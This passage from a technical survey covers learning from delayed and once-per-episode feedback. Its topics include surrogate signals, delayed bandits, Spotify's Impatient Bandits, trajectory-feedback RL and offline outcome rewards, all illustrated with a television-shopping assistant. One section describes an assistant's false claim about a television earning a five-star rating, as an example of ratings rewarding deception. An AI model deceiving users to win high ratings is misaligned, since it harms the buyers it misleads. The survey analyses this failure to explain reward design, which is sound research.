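Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, study a forecaster that predicts whether customers will finish an ebook within 90 days. One day after a purchase, the seller can already see how far the customer has read. The forecaster doesn't choose which books to offer, so this is a prediction problem and not a bandit. Its forecast for book $x$ has two factors:

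$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_z \hat g(y\mid z)\,\hat h(z\mid x).$$

The factor $\hat h$ predicts the early signal $z$ from the book, and the forecaster can update it almost at once. The factor $\hat g$ predicts the outcome from the signal. The forecaster can update $\hat g$ only after outcomes arrive, but all books share it, so outcomes from older books help predict the outcome for a new one. This works only under surrogacy. With the book as the action, surrogacy means that readers who have reached the same page are equally likely to finish, whichever book they are reading.

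When an opponent chooses the order of the books, a forecaster that ignores the signal can have regret of order $D\times N$, where $N$ is the number of books and $D$ is the delay, measured in predictions. The factored forecaster's regret grows with $D+N$. With 1,000 books, a delay of 10,000 predictions, three signal values and two outcomes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is 10 million for the forecaster that ignores the signal and $10{,}000\times2\times3+3\times1{,}000=63{,}000$ for the factored one. If books arrived at random from a fixed distribution, the regret from ignoring the signal would also grow only with $D+N$.

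In simulations, the factored forecaster could still outperform its competitor when a quarter of the signals were noise, but it usually did worse when all of them were. Mann and colleagues therefore added a correction that depends on the individual item as well as the signal. The corrected version outperformed both alternatives on two real datasets, one of software repository activity and one of engagement with marketplace items.

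*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) introduced a bandit model in which each action immediately leads to one of finitely many states, and the reward or loss comes later and depends only on that state. In the paper's example, the state is whether a customer downloads a book. The popularity of books changes over time, but the chance that someone who downloads a book will read it stays constant.

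Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when such states help. Their answer depends on whether the link from state to loss is stochastic (fixed) or adversarial (free to change from round to round). For $K$ actions, $m$ states, a delay of $d$ rounds and $T$ rounds in total, the rates up to logarithmic factors are:

| Link from state to loss | Regret | $K=10$, $m=3$, $d=200$, $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
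|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$ | 14,491 |
| Stochastic | $\sqrt{(K+\min\{m,d\})T}$ | 3,606 |

The adversarial rate is the same as the rate Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found for delayed bandits without any early signal, so observing the state does not help in the worst case. With a stochastic link, observing the state helps if there are fewer states than rounds of delay. In the example, regret comes close to 3,162, the regret of a bandit without delay. The full bound also includes a start-up term of order $d\sqrt{m}$, about 350 here, which does not grow with $T$.

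Surrogacy holds in both rows because the loss in each round depends only on the state. The adversarial case lacks comparability over time. For example, if a software update adds a confusing menu, a support call that used to indicate an unsuitable television may now come from a satisfied owner with a question, so last month's calls are a poor guide to what this month's calls mean.

The algorithm for the stochastic case, MetaBIO, runs on top of an ordinary algorithm for delayed bandits:

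1. The ordinary algorithm picks an action, and the learner observes the state.
2. If at least $d$ losses for that state have already arrived, MetaBIO immediately passes on a slightly optimistic estimate of the state's average loss, as if it were the real loss.
3. Otherwise it waits for the real loss.

It waits in at most $2md$ rounds, which is 1,200 of the million rounds in the example. In simulations with three states and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, it had much lower regret than the same ordinary algorithm without the states. With 14 states and a delay of 4 rounds, it did worse, so Esposito and colleagues also give a version that ignores the states until the accumulated delay is large enough to justify using them.

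Their matching lower bound for the stochastic row assumes that the link from actions to states is adversarial. If that link and the link from states to losses are both stable, each action has a fixed distribution of losses, and the queues of Joulani and colleagues already limit the effect of delay to an added term in the regret. Early states are therefore most useful when the effects of actions on states change over time but the link from states to losses stays stable.

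### Signals that are only partly informative

When surrogacy fails, an early signal can still carry some information about the late outcome. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) uses such partial signals to recommend newly released podcasts on Spotify, aiming for lasting engagement over 60 days. The extended *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) adds a regret bound and a large trial.

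In the podcast data, the reward is the number of days out of 60 on which a listener plays the show. Each show has an unknown vector $\theta$ of average engagement on each day. Data from older shows provide a Gaussian prior for $\theta$, including the correlations in engagement between days. When the first ten days of data arrive, the model updates its estimates for all 60 days and their uncertainty. The learner then uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws one $\theta$ for each show from the updated distribution and recommends the show whose draw has the highest total. A show that might still turn out well therefore continues to be recommended to some listeners.

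The regret bound is the usual one for delayed rewards multiplied by $e^{-V}$, plus a small rounding term. $V$ is the *value of progressive feedback*, the information that early signals add about a show's average reward. In this Gaussian model, $e^{-V}$ is the standard deviation of the uncertainty with early signals divided by the standard deviation without them. If a single early signal has a correlation of 0.9 with the reward, both across shows and across listeners, even unlimited early data leave $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx44\%$ of the initial uncertainty before any full reward arrives. At a correlation of 0.5, 87% remains. Using a surrogate index with the same signal would amount to assuming that no uncertainty remained.

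Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on real listening records for 200 shows. An algorithm that learned only from whether listeners came back on the second day accumulated regret at a steady rate throughout. One that waited for complete rewards did about as badly until day 60, then improved. The algorithm that used partial signals did only slightly worse than an idealised one that received all 60 days of data at once, but it did no better than the one that waited when its prior was uninformative.

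The trial on Spotify involved hundreds of millions of users over two months and compared the new model with one that used only complete 60-day records. For recently released shows, first listens per recommendation shown rose by nearly 30%, and days of listening over the next 60 days rose by more than 50%. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7% and first listens fell slightly. The trial ranked shows by their estimated value and did not deliberately explore, so it supports the prediction model but doesn't test Thompson sampling or the regret bound.

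The theory also assumes that the prior is correct and that new shows resemble old ones. A podcast that releases all its episodes in the first week could look habit-forming and then lose its audience, and the model's predictions for it would be overconfident until later data came in.

### A rating at the end of the conversation

A satisfaction rating at the checkout is an early signal too. For it to be a valid surrogate, shoppers who give the same rating in the same context must benefit equally, whatever the assistant told them. In the television example, two causal paths lead from the answer:

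```
answer --> belief about the television --> rating
answer --> television bought           --> outcome
```

Surrogacy fails because the second path bypasses the rating. The false claim about Television C earns five stars and leads to a purchase with a benefit of −1, while an honest answer can earn the same rating and lead to a purchase with a benefit of 1. Suppose five-star conversations had an average benefit of 0.9 under an assistant that never made false claims. An index built from those records would assign 0.9 to the misled shopper's conversation, although its actual benefit was −1. Liang and colleagues measured how far ratings and benefit diverge in their simulated shop.

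For shoppers who need 3D films, the purchase is a much better signal. Once the learner knows which set a shopper bought and at what price, the assistant's words have no further effect on the score. There are only four states (the three televisions and no purchase), the delay is 4,200 shoppers, and whether a model plays 3D films is the same for every buyer. After the first buyers of Television C have reported back, the assistant can score each later sale of that set on the day it happens. The whole conversation would be a poor choice of state for MetaBIO because the learner would almost never see the same one twice.

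## One score per episode while the learner explores

Suppose now that the buyer of a television gives one score to a conversation of four answers as soon as it ends. Delay is then no longer a problem, and only credit assignment remains. The learner sees the whole conversation and the score. It also decides how to answer the next shopper, so it can try different combinations to find out which answers matter.

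Without further structure, the learner has to search through every possible combination of steps. For texts built from $H$ binary choices, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that an algorithm that receives scores only for finished texts may need on the order of $2^H$ scores, about a million for $H=20$. A learner can avoid this only by assuming something about how the score depends on the steps or on the situations that policies can reach.

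### Recovering step rewards from totals

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) assumes that the score is the sum of the latent rewards, including any random noise in them. For example, a short conversation might have two answers, with two options for each. The latent rewards are in brackets, and the learner sees only the totals in the four cells.

| | Quotes the price (0.1) | Checks the features (0.5) |
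|---|---|---|
| Recommends at once (0.2) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asks about needs first (0.7) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Asking first adds 0.5 whatever the second answer is, and checking the features adds 0.4 whatever the first answer is. Three of the totals therefore determine the fourth, since $0.7+0.8-0.3=1.2$. With ten steps and two options at each, there are 1,024 combinations, but 11 numbers (one total and ten differences) determine all their totals.

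For the general case, let $d_k(s,a)$ be the number of times the learner took action $a$ in state $s$ during episode $k$, and $y_k$ the score. Efroni and colleagues estimate the step rewards by regularised least squares:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\;\sum_k\Bigl(\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)-y_k\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)^2 .$$

With the four totals above and a very small $\lambda$, the estimates are 0.125 and 0.625 for the first answer and 0.175 and 0.575 for the second. The first pair is 0.075 too low and the second 0.075 too high. More data wouldn't correct this, because moving a constant from one step to the other leaves every total unchanged. With the penalty, the estimates are the smallest rewards that fit the totals.

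Every conversation contains exactly one first answer and one second answer, so the two errors cancel in the value of every policy. The differences of 0.5 and 0.4 are also correct. The errors would matter only if someone used the estimates for conversations that can end after the first answer.

The estimates depend on variety in the data. If the assistant always checks the features after asking about needs, and always quotes the price after recommending at once, the only scores are 0.3 and 1.2. These show that the two better answers together add 0.9, but not how much each adds. A single conversation with one better and one worse answer would separate the two contributions, apart from noise.

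### Choosing which episodes to try

The value of a policy is the sum of the step rewards, each weighted by how often the policy is expected to collect it. Efroni and colleagues therefore treat choosing a policy as a *linear bandit*, a bandit in which each option is a list of numbers and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The standard optimistic method adds a bonus to policies whose expected visits differ from those in past episodes. This bonus depends on the whole policy and can't be split into one part per step, so ordinary planning, which works backwards from the last step, doesn't work with it. The resulting optimisation problem is in general computationally intractable.

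Their hybrid algorithm, UCBVI-TS, gets around this by using Thompson sampling for the rewards and optimism for the transitions. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the step rewards from all past totals by least squares.
2. It adds random noise to the estimates, with more noise in directions about which the totals contain little information.
3. It adds a bonus of about $H/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ for each state and action, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of past visits, to encourage learning about the transitions.
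4. It computes the best policy for these altered rewards and the estimated transitions, and runs it.

The noise and the bonus both apply to individual steps, so the last stage is ordinary planning. The noise is largest in the direction that adds a constant to the rewards at one step and subtracts it from those at another, but these changes cancel over the episode, so they don't affect any decision.

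With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are as follows. They assume that $SA\ge H$.

| Transitions | Exploration | Regret at most of order | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Optimism | $SAH\sqrt{T}$ | Intractable in general |
| Known | Thompson sampling | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{T}$ | Tractable |
| Unknown | UCBVI-TS | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ | Tractable |

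For 10 states, four actions and four steps, the bound in each row is about 6.3 times the one above it. The bound for UCBVI-TS is about 250 times $H\sqrt{SAT}$, the best possible rate when the learner sees every step reward. Much of this gap comes from the algorithm and its analysis. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) improved the optimistic bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ for known transitions. For unknown transitions, Zhang and co-authors obtained a nearly optimal bound in 2025, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

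The results above assume fixed reward distributions. If the losses can change adversarially from episode to episode, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, as Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) prove in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*. They also give an algorithm with an optimal regret bound for known transitions.

A policy-gradient method doesn't need step rewards, because it makes every action in an episode more or less likely in proportion to the total score. Efroni and colleagues point out that it can require a number of episodes exponential in $H$ when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

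The learner also needs a record of the states and actions in each episode. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, study a learner that sees only the total score. They still obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, but with a factor that is exponential in $H$, and they prove that such a factor is unavoidable. This isn't a concern for a shop that keeps its chat logs.

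### A thumbs-up instead of a total

People more often give a verdict of "good" or "bad" than a sum of rewards. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that the label follows a logistic model:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\tau)=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot\phi(\tau)\bigr).$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is a vector of $d$ known features of the whole trajectory, such as the number of times the assistant contradicted itself, and $w$ is a vector of unknown weights. There are finitely many states and actions, $\phi(\tau)$ has norm at most 1, and the learner knows an upper bound $B$ on the norm of $w$.

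The goal is to collect as many good labels as possible, which can differ from maximising the expected sum. Suppose the last answer can be safe, adding 1 to $w\cdot\phi$, or risky, adding 4 or subtracting 3 with equal probability. The safe answer adds more on average (1 compared with 0.5). But if $w\cdot\phi$ is −4 before the last answer, the safe answer gives a good label only 5% of the time, compared with 25% for the risky one. At +4, the probabilities are 99% for the safe answer and 87% for the risky one. The best last action therefore depends on the episode so far as well as the current state, so a policy that uses only the current state can be suboptimal.

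Chatterji and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm has regret of at most order

$$\Bigl[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\bigl(d^3+B^{3/2}\bigr)\Bigr]\sqrt{T},$$

plus a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. The quantity $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the values that can occur, and it is of order $e^B$. It appears because labels contain little information where the curve is flat. Raising $w\cdot\phi$ from 0 to 1 raises the share of good labels from 50% to 73%, which a few dozen conversations would reveal. Raising it from 5 to 6 changes the share from 99.3% to 99.8%.

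The bound shows that learning from one label per episode is possible, but it is too large to predict how long learning takes. With one feature for each combination of 10 states, four actions and four steps, $d$ is 160. Regret cannot exceed 1 per episode, and the bound falls below this limit only after about $10^{16}$ episodes, even with $\kappa$ at its minimum of 4.

The algorithm may also take too long to run, since it searches over policies that depend on the whole past. Chatterji and colleagues give a tractable version whose regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, so after a million episodes it is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring other factors. This version requires that the features add up over steps, that features from different steps don't overlap, and that some policy can reach every direction in feature space.

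Du and colleagues choose the other goal, maximising the expected sum of latent step rewards, and treat the label as a noisy reading of those rewards. Policies that depend only on the current state are then sufficient, and a tractable algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The right goal depends on what the label measures. If "good" means that the buyer kept the television, the shop wants more good labels, but if the label is a rough report of how much the buyer benefited, the benefit matters more.

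### How much finer feedback helps

Du and colleagues also study feedback on parts of an episode. They divide the episode into $m$ segments of equal length, each with its own score or label. The effect of $m$ on the best achievable regret depends on the type of feedback. If the judge reports the sum of rewards in each segment, $m$ makes almost no difference, partly because adding up the noisy segment scores gives no better estimate of a policy's total value than observing only their total.

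With good-or-bad labels, the difference can be large. In the 2026 follow-up, Liu, Wang and colleagues replace the table of states with $d$ known features in which both rewards and transitions are linear. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward for a step. For known transitions, the lower bound is of order

$$e^{Hr_{\max}/(2m)}\,d\sqrt{mT}.$$

With ten steps and $r_{\max}=1$, the part that depends on $m$ is:

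| Labels per episode | $e^{H/(2m)}\sqrt{m}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 148 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second label. The exponential factor has the same cause as $\kappa$, which is that the totals of long segments can lie far out on the flat parts of the logistic curve, where almost all labels are the same. If totals stay between −1 and 1, the factor for a single label is only $e^{0.5}\approx1.6$. Liu, Wang and colleagues also let the learner choose the segments based on what happens in the episode, but they found no substantial advantage over equal lengths in their analysis.

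A shop that can collect only one judgment per conversation would therefore do better to ask for a graded score than a thumbs-up, provided the grades track the sum. A five-star scale has the same weakness as the binary label if nearly every buyer gives five stars.

### Learning rewards and values together

Any outcome can be written as a sum of step rewards if the state contains the whole conversation so far, because the last step can then carry the entire reward. But with 10 possible answers and 10 possible replies per turn, there are a million states before the fourth answer, and a bound that grows with $S^2$ is useless. The learner has to generalise from the conversations it has seen to ones it hasn't. Linear features are one way to do this. In *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024) prove that linear features allow regret of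 order $\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $H$.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) allows much more general functions, such as neural networks. The learner has a class of candidate reward functions $R$ and a class of candidate value functions $f$. Each $f_h(s,a)$ is a guess at $Q^*_h(s,a)$, the expected reward from step $h$ on if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The true functions satisfy the *Bellman equation*, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best action in the next state. A learner with process feedback can check a guess against this equation one step at a time, but a learner with one score per episode has to guess the immediate rewards as well.

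In each round, the algorithm picks the pair that maximises

$$\lambda\,f_1(s_1)-L_{\text{Bellman}}(f,R)-L_{\text{total}}(R),$$

where $f_1(s_1)$ is the value that $f$ assigns to the best first action. This first term makes the learner optimistic, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $L_{\text{total}}$ is the squared difference between the predicted and the observed score, summed over past episodes:

$$L_{\text{total}}(R)=\sum_{(\tau,y)}\Bigl(\sum_{h=1}^{H}R_h(s_h,a_h)-y\Bigr)^2 .$$

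$L_{\text{Bellman}}$ adds up, over all past steps, the squared difference between $f_h(s_h,a_h)$ and $R_h(s_h,a_h)+\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')$. It then subtracts the smallest sum that could be achieved by replacing $f_h$ with a function from a third, helper class. This removes errors due to chance. For example, if an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, the correct value of 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time.

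The algorithm then collects $H$ episodes with the policy that follows $f$. In the first episode, this policy chooses only the first action, and a fixed reference policy chooses the rest. In the second it chooses the first two actions, and so on until it chooses every action in the last episode. In the four-turn conversation, suppose that the average score is 0.6 if the reference policy takes over after the first answer, and 0.2 if it takes over after the second, third or fourth. The second answer then lowers the average score by 0.4 compared with the reference policy's answer. The algorithm never computes such differences explicitly, but the data from these episodes let the two losses reflect them.

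After enough rounds, a random choice among the policies used is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. The total number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. Here $d$ measures the size of the function classes, roughly their number of parameters. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the *coverability* of the problem. To find it, one looks for a distribution $\mu_h$ over states and actions at each step that covers all candidate policies as evenly as possible:

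$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{h,\pi,s,a}\;\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. If the only decision is a choice among five answers, the best $\mu$ gives each a probability of 1/5, and $C_{\text{cov}}=5$. Coverability depends on the transitions and on the candidate policies, but not on the form of the rewards.

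For $C_{\text{cov}}=100$, $d=10$, $H=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 6.4 million episodes, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues report that their bound is larger than that of a standard algorithm that observes every step reward by a factor of only about $H$. When coverability is limited, one score per episode is therefore nearly as good as a score for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie had reached a similar conclusion for recorded data.

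The theorem assumes the following:

- The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the score equals it on average.
- Both classes satisfy realizability, so one contains the true reward function and the other the true optimal value function.
- The helper class is *complete*. If one takes any candidate value function for the next step and any candidate reward function, and works out the value one step earlier, the result must lie in the helper class.

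Completeness is the hardest of these to justify, because enlarging the class of value functions also adds to what the helper class must contain. Small violations are allowed, but if the classes contain the right functions only up to an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, the final policy can lose an additional amount of order $C_{\text{cov}}H^2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$. With the same figures and an error of 0.001, this is 1.6, more than the whole range of rewards. The theorem covers only the number of episodes, not computing time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation is computationally inefficient.

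### Why fitting the rewards first can fail

Chen and colleagues show that a simpler learner can remain suboptimal forever. It fits a reward function to the scores, treats the function's step rewards as if they had been observed, and runs a standard exploration algorithm. Their example has two steps and two actions. The first action makes no difference, and the learner considers only two reward functions.

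| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Action 1 is better by 0.01. If the learner has taken only action 2, both functions fit its data perfectly. Suppose it settles on the wrong one. It then has four candidate value functions to choose from:

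| Candidate | Value at the start | Second step, actions 1 and 2 | Squared Bellman error per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^1$ (true) | 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.08 |
| $Q^2$ | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.04 |
| $Q^3$ | 0.59 | 0.38 and 0.39 | 0.04 |
| $Q^4$ | 0.39 | 0.38 and 0.39 | 0 |

The errors in the last column are computed with the wrong rewards on episodes with action 2. The exploration algorithm keeps every candidate whose accumulated error is below a threshold and follows the one with the highest starting value. Whenever $Q^1$ or $Q^2$ is kept, $Q^3$ is kept too and has a higher starting value. Once $Q^3$ is eliminated, only $Q^4$ is left. Both $Q^3$ and $Q^4$ recommend action 2, so the learner never takes action 1 and never sees the total of 0.40 that would reveal the mistake. It stays at least 0.01 below the optimum, however many episodes it runs.

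The loss in this worst case is small, and the proof assumes that the learner picks the wrong function whenever the two fit equally well. Handing over to a reference policy would help if that policy took action 1, but not if it always took action 2.

The joint objective solves the problem by being optimistic about the rewards as well. When the data contain only action 2, two pairs have no error: $Q^1$ with the true rewards, which has a starting value of 0.40, and $Q^4$ with the wrong rewards, which has a starting value of 0.39. Once there is enough data to outweigh the inflated value of $Q^3$, the learner prefers the first pair and takes action 1. The total of 0.40 then rules out the wrong rewards, under which the total would be 0.38.

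RLHF also fits its reward model first. The example doesn't show that this always fails, since one noiseless judgment of an episode with action 1 would distinguish the two reward functions. It can fail when people judge only behaviour that the current reward model already favours.

### When the next state is certain

If each action leads to exactly one next state, the learner doesn't need a separate reward function. The Bellman equation then contains no average, so the reward of a step is the value of the action minus the value of the next state. Every candidate $f$ therefore predicts a total score by itself:

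$$R^f(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Bigl[f_h(s_h,a_h)-\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')\Bigr],$$

with the value after the last step set to 0. The learner fits this prediction directly to the observed scores and again adds a bonus for a high value at the start.

The transitions in the two-action example are certain, so this method applies there. For an episode with action 2, $Q^1$ correctly predicts $0.40-0.20+0.19=0.39$. $Q^4$ also predicts 0.39, while $Q^2$ predicts 0.19 and $Q^3$ predicts 0.59. Once the data have ruled out $Q^3$, the learner optimistically chooses $Q^1$ and takes action 1.

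This version doesn't need a reward class, a helper class or completeness, and it collects one episode per round instead of $H$. But its bound grows with $H^4$ instead of $H^3$ and uses coverability averaged over starting states, which can be larger. The assumption holds when a language model writes a single answer, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, but it fails in a conversation because the assistant can't know in advance what the shopper will reply.

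### An exponential gap between one score and a score per step

Learning from one score per episode can still take far more episodes than learning from a score per step. Chen and colleagues prove this with a problem that has only two steps and known transitions. Each reward is *generalised linear*, meaning a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of $d$ features. With process feedback, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. With outcome feedback, any algorithm needs exponentially many episodes in $d$ to get within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least 3/4.

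The actions are $N$ arrows of length 1 in $d$-dimensional space. One of them, $v$, is the hidden target. Let $x$ be the inner product of the first action with $v$, which is 1 if the learner has found the target and smaller otherwise. The arrows are spread out so that $x$ is at most 2/3 for every wrong choice. The second state is simply the first action, and the second action has no effect. The rewards are

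$$R_1=\tfrac13\bigl[1+x+\max(x-\tfrac23,0)\bigr],\qquad R_2=\tfrac13\,[1-x].$$

| $x$ | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| 1 (target) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

With process feedback, the second reward shows how close each first action was to the target, even when it was far off, and attempts in different directions together locate $v$. But $x$ cancels out of the total, so every wrong action has a total of 2/3, however close it was, and the learner sees only success, with that probability, or failure. It therefore has to try the arrows one after another, each often enough to tell a success rate of 78% from one of 67%.

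There can be at least $1.5^{d/2}$ such arrows. For $d=100$, this is about 640 million, while $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is one million. The difficulty comes from adding two simple functions whose informative parts cancel. With binary labels it came from flat curves, but here both rewards change steadily with $x$. Such cancellation is harmless with linear rewards, because anything that cancels in every total has no effect on any policy's value.

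This result is consistent with the upper bound of order $C_{\text{cov}}dH^3/\varepsilon^2$. The bound is polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$, but $C_{\text{cov}}$ is exponential in $d$ for this problem, so the bound permits exponentially many episodes. Any of the $N$ arrows could be the target, so realizability requires a candidate value function for each, and the policy that follows that function takes the corresponding arrow as its first action with certainty. Under any distribution $\mu_1$, at least one arrow has probability at most $1/N$, so the ratio for its policy, and hence $C_{\text{cov}}$, is at least $N$. A learner with process feedback can avoid this exponential dependence because it can use the form of the individual rewards, which coverability does not take into account.

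A language model's coverability depends on which policies one considers. If they may produce any text at all, it is astronomically large. If none of them produces any text more than 100 times as often as the starting model does, the starting model can serve as $\mu$, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 100.

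## One score per episode in recorded data

A shop that wants to train a new assistant may have only an archive of the old assistant's conversations, each with one score. The learner has to estimate from this archive how well a different way of answering would have done, because it can no longer try out combinations of answers to see which ones matter. The result therefore depends on how well the archive covers what the new assistant would do.

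### Covering steps and covering whole episodes

Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the records, with $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ as in the definition of coverability. *Concentrability* is the largest ratio between how often a target policy visits a state and action and how often the recorded policy does:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)} .$$

The same ratio, defined for whole trajectories, can be far larger. Suppose the old assistant chose between two answers by a fair coin toss in each of ten turns, and the state is just the turn number. A policy that always gives the first answer chooses it with probability 1, compared with 1/2 in the records, so $C=2$. But only one recorded conversation in 1,024 contains that policy's full sequence of answers, so the trajectory ratio is 1,024. With twenty turns, $C$ is still 2, but the trajectory ratio is about a million.

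When the records contain a score for every step, the smaller ratio is usually the one that matters, because the learner can estimate each step separately. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the records also need to cover only single steps, not whole trajectories, when there is one score per conversation, even though the learner can then check its estimates only against totals.

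### Filling in the missing step rewards

Their method turns any offline algorithm for step rewards into one for totals:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a reward function by least squares, so that its step rewards add up to the recorded scores.
3. On the second half, fill in the fitted step rewards as if someone had observed them.
4. Run the offline algorithm on the second half.

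Fitting the rewards first can fail online because the learner may never take the action that would reveal its mistake. With recorded data, a finite $C$ guarantees that the recorded policy takes every action the target policy might take.

Suppose that totals lie between 0 and 1, and that a finite class $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions contains the true one. Write $V_\pi$ for the true value of a policy and $\hat V_\pi$ for its value under the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

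$$|\hat V_\pi-V_\pi|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. To get the error below $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs about $H^3C/\varepsilon^2$ records, leaving out the logarithm. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder than process feedback, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

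### How errors in totals limit errors in steps

The proof rests on what Jia and colleagues call the change of trajectory measure lemma. Let $f(s,a)$ be the error of the fitted reward for one step, and $f(\tau)$ the sum of these errors over an episode. Up to logarithms,

$$\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[f(\tau)^2\bigr]\;\lesssim\;H^3\,C(\pi)\;\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[f(\tau)^2\bigr].$$

If the fitted rewards predict the recorded totals well, they also predict the new policy's totals well, with a loss of accuracy that depends only on step coverage.

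This is surprising because errors in the fitted reward can cancel within an episode. If the fitted reward is too high for one answer and too low for the next, its totals for the recorded episodes may look right, but a new policy might combine only answers that it overrates. The argument against this concern has three parts.

First, the past and the future are independent given the current state, because the process is a Markov decision process and the recorded policy looks only at that state. The errors before and after a state therefore can't systematically offset each other, and if either part varied a lot, the total would too. So if the errors in the totals are small, both parts must be nearly constant at any state that the records visit often. Second, states where this fails must be rare in the records, and the new policy visits them at most $C$ times as often. Third, in an episode that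 avoids such states, the accumulated error stays close to a fixed value at every step, so the total error is small.

In the example of ten coin-toss turns, suppose the fitted reward is 0.1 too high for one answer in each turn and 0.1 too low for the other. These errors partly cancel in the records, so the mean squared error of the total is $10\times0.1^2=0.1$. A policy that always picks the overrated answer has an error of 1 on every total, so its mean squared error is also 1. That is 10 times the error in the records, far less than the trajectory ratio of 1,024.

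The lemma gives a factor of $H^3C=2{,}000$ here, which is worse than the trajectory ratio of 1,024. With $C=2$ and constants left out, the lemma's factor is smaller than the trajectory ratio only for episodes of 12 or more turns. A sharper inequality by Yuan and co-authors bounds the squared average error with a factor of $HC$, which is 20 here.

### When the coverage assumption holds

The ratio in the example is small because the state is described by the turn number. If the state contains the whole conversation so far, as it usually does for a language model, the last state and action identify the entire trajectory. The two ratios are then essentially equal, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in discussing models that choose one token at a time. The theorem still holds, but $C$ is 1,024 after ten turns and about a million after twenty.

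The result is therefore most useful when different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot reaches the same position by different routes. A shop could try to summarise a conversation by whether the assistant has asked about the shopper's needs and checked the features. This works only if nothing else in the conversation affects the later rewards or the shopper's replies. The old assistant's choices must also depend only on the summary. If it checked the features only after conversations that began in a certain way, and the summary left out how they began, errors could still cancel in every record.

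The recorded data must also cover policies that the shop would never want to use. Step 3 fixes one set of rewards, and the algorithm in step 4 may choose any candidate policy, including one whose rewards the fit overestimates. The guarantee for the chosen policy therefore uses the largest $C(\pi)$ over all candidates. If the old assistant recommended Television A in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and Television B in half of them, the largest $C(\pi)$ is 1,000, even if always recommending B is best. Jia and colleagues show that the guarantee for a pessimistic version, which fits a separate reward function for each policy, depends only on $C(\pi)$ for the best policy, which is 2 here.

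### Pessimism with one score per episode

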